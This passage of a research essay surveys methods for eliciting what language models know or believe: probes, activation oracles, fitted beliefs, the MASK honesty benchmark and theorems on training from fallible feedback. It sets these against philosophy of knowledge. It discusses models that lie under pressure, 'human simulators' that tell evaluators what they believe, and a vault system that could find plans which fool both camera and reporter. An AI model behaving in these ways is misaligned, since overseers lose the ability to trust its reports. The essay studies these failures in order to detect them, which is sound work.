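The model's knowledge of the fact is the average of K(*q*) over all paraphrases of the question, and the model knows the fact fully if the average is 1. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its internal activity gives a clearly higher average than any score based on its output probabilities.

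Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another language model to judge which were right. A linear probe on the activations ranked the answers better than the output probabilities did in every comparison. The relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right.

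One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There were two acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

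This counts as full knowledge, but the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. Ranking an answer first is compatible with doubting it, so the measure does not require outright belief. It also does not exclude luck, since a random order of the six answers would put both right ones on top one time in 15. A preference for names that appear in the question would put them there every time. Longer lists of wrong answers make guessing less likely to succeed, but they have no such effect on shortcuts like this one.

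The definition covers all paraphrases, so applying it in full would test part of safety, but the experiment used only one wording of each question to save computation. A model with the narrow recall of case C could get a perfect score if that wording happened to be familiar.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a simpler measure of how much knowledge a model retains. It trains a probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, then reports the average probability the probe gives to right answers in the test set. Because this average leaves out the wrong answers, a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.9 would score very well. Training on both right and wrong answers makes such a probe unlikely, but a high average alone does not show that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

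### When the knowledge is already in the output

A probe can outperform a model's answers for a simpler reason than hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. In half the cases, a single edit had made the conclusion invalid. The model always answered "yes", so it was right half the time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

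Most of this information was also in the model's output. The model always answered "yes", but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and separated the two groups with a score of 0.89. Raising the cut-off for "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the output difference.

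Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possibilities when a model's answers are uninformative. If the output difference ranks the cases well, the cut-off is wrong. If only a probe ranks them well, the information is concealed, meaning that it does not reach the output, not that the model intends to hide it. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the information.

Researchers also studied the more usual experiment, in which probes classify answers that a model has written freely. On new material, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes on the activations. Measurements of hidden knowledge therefore need a comparison that uses only the answer text. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a probe is right because of a cue in the answer or because of what the model represents about the question.

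A second task removes such cues. An ant follows a list of moves, and the model judges a claim such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)". Each false position is the true end of another path in the dataset, so a probe given only the position scored 0.50, which is chance. The task is also a limited test of sensitivity, because the same claim is true in one prompt and false in another. For short paths, a probe on the model's activations scored 0.70 and the output difference scored 0.59. For long paths, they scored only 0.58 and 0.54, so there was almost nothing to elicit. The logic questions are a weaker test of sensitivity, because editing a conclusion changes the claim instead of the facts that make it true.

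### Allowing for claims that are neither true nor false

The probes described so far have no separate category for claims the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* argues that this is a mistake, and that human labels don't reliably show what a model knows. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no grounds for rejecting it. A probe trained to classify the model's internal state as "false" in this case would be learning what the researchers know rather than what the model knows.

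The alternative is to define the three categories by the support that a claim φ has from the model's internal knowledge K:

- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

The researchers approximate these categories by training three probes, each of which separates one category from the other two. The probes learn which tokens carry the relevant information instead of always using the last one. The researchers then combine the probes' outputs into three probabilities and convert these into a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set may contain several labels if the result is uncertain.

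The researchers tested this on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They used statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as examples that were neither true nor false. The models represented these differently from both true and false statements. Some common probes that only distinguish true from false did worse than simply asking the model.

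This approach is more promising than one that forces a choice, because an ideal version would put the lucky guess of case B under "neither". But the actual probes learned "neither" from invented names, so they may partly detect unfamiliar words, much as Saynova and colleagues' classifier may have detected unfamiliar people. A statement about a real but obscure village would still be labelled "true" or "false" in the training data, even if the model knew nothing about the village. The promised 90% also refers to agreement with people's labels. Even an ideal version would fail on the jammed gauge of case D, because the model has plenty of internal support for "no wind".

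### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". At each placeholder, the researchers replace the oracle's own activation *h* with

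*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is an activation from the model under study and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The added part therefore always has the same length as *h*. Training used about a million examples, which asked for the content of hidden instructions, yes/no judgements about a text, or the words before or after a passage.

One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Giving the same word for every model would score about 5%, so the oracle's answers must have depended to some extent on what each model had learned. The test did not examine whether the models' internal states change with the outside world.

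In a second test, the researchers asked oracles about the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. They had trained models on these details, but the prompt gave only the person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The models themselves resembled case C. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. When an oracle fails here, it is hard to say whether it has misread the activations or the fact is only weakly represented.

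Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) discuss a further problem, text inversion, in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. An oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, and then work out an answer from that text alone. Such an oracle would be much like a human simulator, reporting what the text suggests rather than what the model represents.

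Better training data and other changes improved the oracles, but their answers still often include invented details. In the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that asking for ten answers per item and keeping only the items where at least eight agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four fifths of the items. Agreement between an oracle's answers makes a misreading less likely, but it doesn't correct errors in the state being read. An oracle could still answer "no wind" all ten times after the gauge has jammed.

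### Inferring one belief from many answers

The study *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses no activations at all. For each of 500 cases in each of three areas, the researchers gave a model 16 prompts about the same uncertain event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then looked for a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, that would explain all the responses. For a yes/no decision, the fitted relationship is

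log[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × log[*z* / (1 − *z*)], with β > 0

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. To test the result, they inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%.

A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other responses. In the best models, it accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For instance, if the full set ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone ordered 87%, and chance was 50%, the share would be 37/40, or 92.5%. Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

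This is good evidence that capable models have something like a stable degree of belief, and that one can often find it by asking. But the method fits *z* using only the model's answers, not whether the event actually happened. A model with a consistent misconception would therefore do just as well, and so would one that consistently pretended to believe something.

The researchers also let two models reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written. If some of that reasoning leads to false beliefs, a true belief reached through other reasoning may be unsafe. The study did not measure how often the beliefs were false.

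### Which conditions the experiments test

Accuracy on labelled questions doesn't show whether any single correct answer came from knowledge or luck, because a recalled fact and a lucky guess are both marked correct. It reveals the narrow recall in case C only if researchers reword the questions, and the fault in case D only if some labels come from windy days after the gauge jammed. More questions of the same kind would only make the accuracy figure more precise.

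The table shows which conditions each kind of experiment tests, regardless of how well the models or methods did. The term "true belief" assumes that what a method reads from a model is a belief, and "reliability" means reliability only on the questions used.

| Method or experiment | True belief | Reliability | Sensitivity | Safety | Aptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: different prompts and a misleading prefix | No |
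| Distracting features | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: added words and opinions | Partly: shows when a method follows the wrong feature |
| Quirky models | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: mainly a change of name | No |
| Ranking of answers | Partly: the top answer need not be believed | Yes | No | In the definition, but not in the experiment | No |
| Ant task | Yes | Yes | Partly: facts in the prompt | No | Partly: excludes cues in the answer |
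| Three-way probe | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly: looks for claims without support |
| Activation oracles | Yes | Yes | Partly: different secret words | Partly: repeated answers from the oracle | No |
| Inferred latent beliefs | Partly: belief but not truth | No | No | No | No |

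## Whether elicitation should aim at belief or at knowledge

Researchers who score an elicitation method against the truth penalize it for faithfully reporting a model's mistakes. That is unfair if the aim is to recover what the model believes, but reasonable if the aim is to recover only what it knows. Researchers can also report the belief together with separate evidence about how far to trust it.

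### The case for belief

Honesty usually means saying what one believes to be true, so an honest witness can be mistaken. By this standard, a faithful reporter has to pass on a model's false beliefs and those that are true only by luck.

Friedl and colleagues make this precise by describing the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and giving the AI system, or agent, its own, possibly wrong, model of that network. Suppose the agent observes *o* and someone asks it for the value of a variable Y.

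- The answer *y* is truthful if Y = *y*.
- The answer *y* is honest if Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′, where Pr is the probability in the agent's own model.

In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report an offside and the referee calls it, the call is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores them and wrongly disallows a goal. He is honest too, but his error comes from a false belief about his linesmen. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) also separates honesty from truthfulness, defining a statement as honest if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true.

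Friedl and colleagues aim for honesty because any agent can be honest, whereas an agent may lack the information to be truthful. Developers can also encourage honesty without seeing the agent's beliefs. For example, if a referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms, his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely.

Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of a model's best guess, so a model that thinks the diamond is 51% likely to be safe gives the same honest answer as one that is 99.9% sure. They note that one could ask for a probability instead, though the definition of honesty would then have to change. Asking for a probability would be more useful to the SmartVault's owner. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time, which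 leaves out omissions and differences in confidence.

### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers are the same under two conditions. The first is that the agent has enough information, meaning that anything it observes leaves only one possible value of Y. The second is that the agent is capable enough that it would choose nearly the best policy however the environment's probabilities shifted.

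The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that such an agent must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. The agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most *c*δ, where δ is the most reward the agent ever loses compared with the best policy and *c* is a constant. The true value of Y has probability 1 given the observation, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *c*δ. If *c*δ is below 1/2, the true value is the agent's best guess.

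The theorem covers almost all environments with a single decision, provided the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision affects the reward only directly. The last condition would fail if the reward depended on what people did after hearing the answer. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

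Where the theorem applies, it hardly matters whether elicitation aims at belief or at knowledge, because the agent's best guess is right for every observation that has any chance of occurring. That is a stricter standard than most versions of safety. But few real cases meet the theorem's first condition. Even linesmen who are right 99% of the time fail to meet it, as does a jammed gauge.

### Training on fallible feedback

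Two further theorems concern what training produces when an evaluator rewards answers it judges correct. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator believes, and the human simulator is one kind.

In the first theorem, the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that in some training situation the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Every agent that is fully capable by the standard of the training reward is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the diamond is a fake but 90% sure the evaluator will think it is real. If agreeing with the evaluator earns one point, answering "real" earns 0.9 points on average and answering "fake" earns 0.1. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If an evaluator mislabels 5% of the diamonds at random, the truth is still the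 best prediction of its verdict.

In the second case, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward in training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between agents equally capable on the training situations may produce either. This impossibility result shows only that such a strategy cannot guarantee honesty, not how likely it is to produce the simulator. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal activity, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

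Rewarding only answers that amount to knowledge would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to judge which answers those were.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Many tests that developers describe as measuring honesty measure whether a model's answers are true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a reason to make a false statement about the claim. They also ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes/no claim. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The honesty score compares the model's statement under pressure with this belief, and the accuracy score compares the belief with the truth.

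*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes several forms of pressure on the model. For instance, some prompts ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it will stand by a false statement it has already made.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Ten of the best known lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models of late 2026 may be quite different, but the results show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

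The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. The larger problem for ELK is that the benchmark treats what a model says without pressure as its belief. A human simulator would say that the diamond was safe with or without pressure, so it would count as honest even if its internal state represented the diamond as gone.

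A test for ELK would have to compare the model's statements with its internal state instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses to be true. It adds that if researchers can't tell what a model assesses to be true, honesty has no working definition.

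### The case for knowledge

The SmartVault's owner wants to know where the diamond is, and the model's beliefs matter to them only as a way of finding out.

Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, explains the concept of knowledge by imagining a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching might ask a person at the top of a tree. Craig thinks people developed the concept to pick out good informants like this one. According to Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, such an informant must, among other things, be honest, be recognisable as a good informant, and be as likely to be right as the inquirer's purposes require.

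At this stage, nobody minds if the informant is right by luck. That changes when people start recommending informants to others. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, quotes Craig as explaining that the person making the recommendation doesn't know what will depend on the answer, and so sets the standard very high. An informant who was right by luck would not meet that standard. One objection is that it is too high for everyday questions, such as where to get the best coffee.

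Both points apply to AI systems. A company that releases a model is recommending an informant to millions of people without knowing what they will use it for, so a high standard makes sense. The SmartVault's owner knows what is at stake and can choose a standard to match, which may be quite low for a warning.

Craig's informants have to be honest, but a person can know something and refuse to tell anyone. Knowledge therefore cannot replace honesty as a target for ELK. A model that knows the diamond is gone but reports that it is safe is no use as an informant.

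Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, develops Craig's distinction between an informant, whom people ask and trust, and a mere source of information, such as a clock. A reporter that answers questions is more like an informant, and a probe is more like a clock. In one of Fricker's examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours tell the time by his regular habits. If he oversleeps, they may be disappointed, but he hasn't let them down. But if someone asks him the time and he reads it from a watch he knows is unreliable, without warning them, he does let them down.

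Suppose a weather model knows its gauge is jammed and answers "no wind" because most days are calm, without mentioning the jam. The model is honest, but it is much like Kant with his unreliable watch. The user needed to be told about the gauge, whether or not it makes sense to feel let down by a model.

### Whether a reliable source makes a true report better

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge should be worth more than true belief, since someone with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as someone who knows the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains Plato's answer that knowledge is tied down to the truth. A traveller who knows the way is less likely to turn back if the road at first seems to lead in the wrong direction.

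Reliabilism has trouble explaining this extra value. Zagzebski points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. If the same holds for true beliefs, a true report that the diamond is safe is no better for having come from a reliable model. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of a belief's being true seems to swamp any value its reliable source would add.

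But people can taste coffee, whereas the diamond's owner has to decide whether to rely on the report before finding out if it is true. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, takes an example from Piller in which someone can choose one of two bundles of lottery tickets, one with 100 tickets and the other with 10. One of the 110 tickets is the winner, and it happens to be in the smaller bundle. The larger bundle is therefore worthless, but the person should still choose it, because if every ticket is equally likely to win, it has a 91% chance of containing the winner.

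Dutant concludes that knowledge has a higher expected value than true belief but is not more valuable. He is discussing people's own beliefs, and the expected values depend on what those people know. Applying his conclusion to someone who relies on a model's beliefs is a further step, but it seems safe.

A source's reliability also matters for its later reports. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson argue that someone who formed one true belief reliably is more likely to form others. Dutant objects that the first belief is only a sign of a good method and doesn't cause the later successes. A sign is enough for the diamond's owner, who wants to know whether to trust tomorrow's report.

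Some philosophers think that reliability or justification is valuable but that also excluding Gettier cases adds nothing. That is plausible for Smith, who was right about the coins by accident and may never be in such a situation again. It is less plausible for case D, because the gauge that prevents the model from knowing will mislead it on the next windy day.

### What an accuracy of 86% conceals

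The accuracy of a reporter's answers, like that of a probe's readings, does not reveal whether the errors come from the reporter or from the model's state, but the remedies differ. Suppose the state is right about 90% of a set of yes/no claims, the reporter reproduces it 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The share of correct reports is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

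The result would be the same if the state were right 95% of the time and the reporter reproduced it 90% of the time. The table shows the expected outcomes for 1,000 claims.

| | State 90% right, reporter 95% faithful | State 95% right, reporter 90% faithful |
|---|---|---|
| State right, reported faithfully | 855 | 855 |
| State right, misreported | 45 | 95 |
| State wrong, reported faithfully | 95 | 45 |
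| State wrong, misreported | 5 | 5 |
| Correct reports | 860 | 860 |

Both systems give 140 wrong reports. In the first, 95 of these are honest mistakes, where the reporter passes on what the model represents. Better sensors or training data might correct them, but a more faithful reporter would not. A perfect reporter would raise accuracy only to 90%, whereas a perfect state would raise it to 95%. In the second system the two figures are reversed, because most of the errors come from the reporter. To find out which system they have, researchers need to compare the reports with the state as well as with the truth.

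In both systems, five reports are true only because two errors cancel. An accuracy test counts them as successes, even though the reporter has failed and the model has no knowledge to report.

Training the reporter to give more correct answers can produce a worse reporter. In the first system, a perfect translator would be right about 90% of the claims. If people can judge 98% of the training claims correctly, a human simulator would do better than the translator on those claims, but it would fail when the camera showed a convincing fake. This is a strong reason to judge the reporter by its faithfulness to the model's state, even if the owner ultimately wants the truth.

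The state's errors and the reporter's errors may not be independent either. If the state is right 90% of the time and the reporter is 95% faithful, accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the reporter misreports claims the state gets right or claims it gets wrong. A human simulator's errors would be concentrated where the model is right and people are wrong, so the 5% of claims it misreports could include every well-hidden theft.

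### Reporting belief together with evidence

The reporter could therefore aim only at the model's belief, while someone separately collects evidence about how far to trust that belief. People already treat what others tell them this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a friend who is a highly reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and then a stranger tells you the same. You clearly have good reason to believe the friend, but it is less clear that you should believe the stranger.

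For a model, the evidence could include how often its state was right on similar questions, whether the state changes when someone rewords the question, which sensors it depends on, and when someone last checked those sensors. Researchers could then use the conditions from the theory of knowledge to help decide what evidence to collect, without having to settle which conditions knowledge requires.

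Reporting a model's beliefs along with evidence about which ones amount to knowledge requires no more information than reporting only its knowledge, because anyone who withholds the other beliefs must already have that evidence. It also lets users with different needs set different standards. However, many users will ignore the evidence or lack the time to interpret it, so a developer could reasonably set a threshold for them on routine questions.

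A harder problem is that most of the evidence has to come from questions people can check, and the model may be less reliable on the others. If the model supplies the evidence, researchers also have to get it to report that evidence honestly. They can avoid some of this difficulty by collecting evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reports, for example by comparing a wind gauge's readings with those from a nearby station.

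### The targets applied to the test cases

The table shows what an ideal reporter would output in each case if its target were belief, knowledge, or belief accompanied by evidence.

| Case | Belief | Knowledge only | Belief with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the stable fact | Paris is in France | Paris is in France | Paris is in France; the same in every wording tested |
| B, the lucky guess | The village is to the north | No answer | The village is to the north; but the model also leans towards "yes" when asked if it is to the south |
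| C, narrow recall | Berlin or Hamburg, depending on the wording | Berlin in familiar wordings, or no answer | Berlin; but some other wordings give Hamburg |
| D, the jammed gauge | No wind | No answer | No wind, if the gauge is working |
| Tampered camera | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone, or no answer | The diamond is gone; with the rate of false alarms |

Case B doesn't fit Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty. They assume that an agent has a single set of probabilities, but no such set makes the village more likely than not to be north of the town and also more likely than not to be south of it. If this model has no settled belief, a reporter should indicate that, and one that always gives a best guess would hide it.

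In case D, restricting reports to knowledge works only if someone has noticed that the gauge is jammed. Otherwise the reporter would probably answer "no wind", as it would if it aimed at belief. Stating that the answer depends on the gauge helps even before anyone knows about the fault, because it tells the user what to check.

Aiming only at knowledge is most dangerous with the tampered camera. Suppose that 1% of the plans whose predicted video looks good would lose the diamond. Suppose also that the reporter is right 86% of the time, both for those plans and for the harmless ones. If it warns that a plan would lose the diamond, the chance that the warning is correct is

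(0.01 × 0.86) / (0.01 × 0.86 + 0.99 × 0.14) = 5.8%

About 94% of the warnings are therefore false alarms. No single warning would give the owner knowledge that the diamond was going to be lost, and a strict filter might well drop them all. But if the owner rejects every plan that comes with a warning, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.16%. This rules out about 15% of the plans, which is worthwhile if other plans are nearly as good. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody can work out how the tampering would happen.

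Their definition of success does not fully protect such warnings, because it rules out a bad answer only if the model unambiguously "knows" that another is better. A reporter could meet this definition and still answer "yes" when asked whether a valuable diamond is still there, even if the model suspected a theft and the owner would want to hear about that suspicion.

A "yes" needs much stronger evidence. The 0.16% figure assumes that the owner picks at random from the plans that carry no warning. The SmartVault instead searches for plans that look good, and if its plans also have to get past the reporter, it may find the rare bad ones that look good on camera and draw no warning from the reporter.
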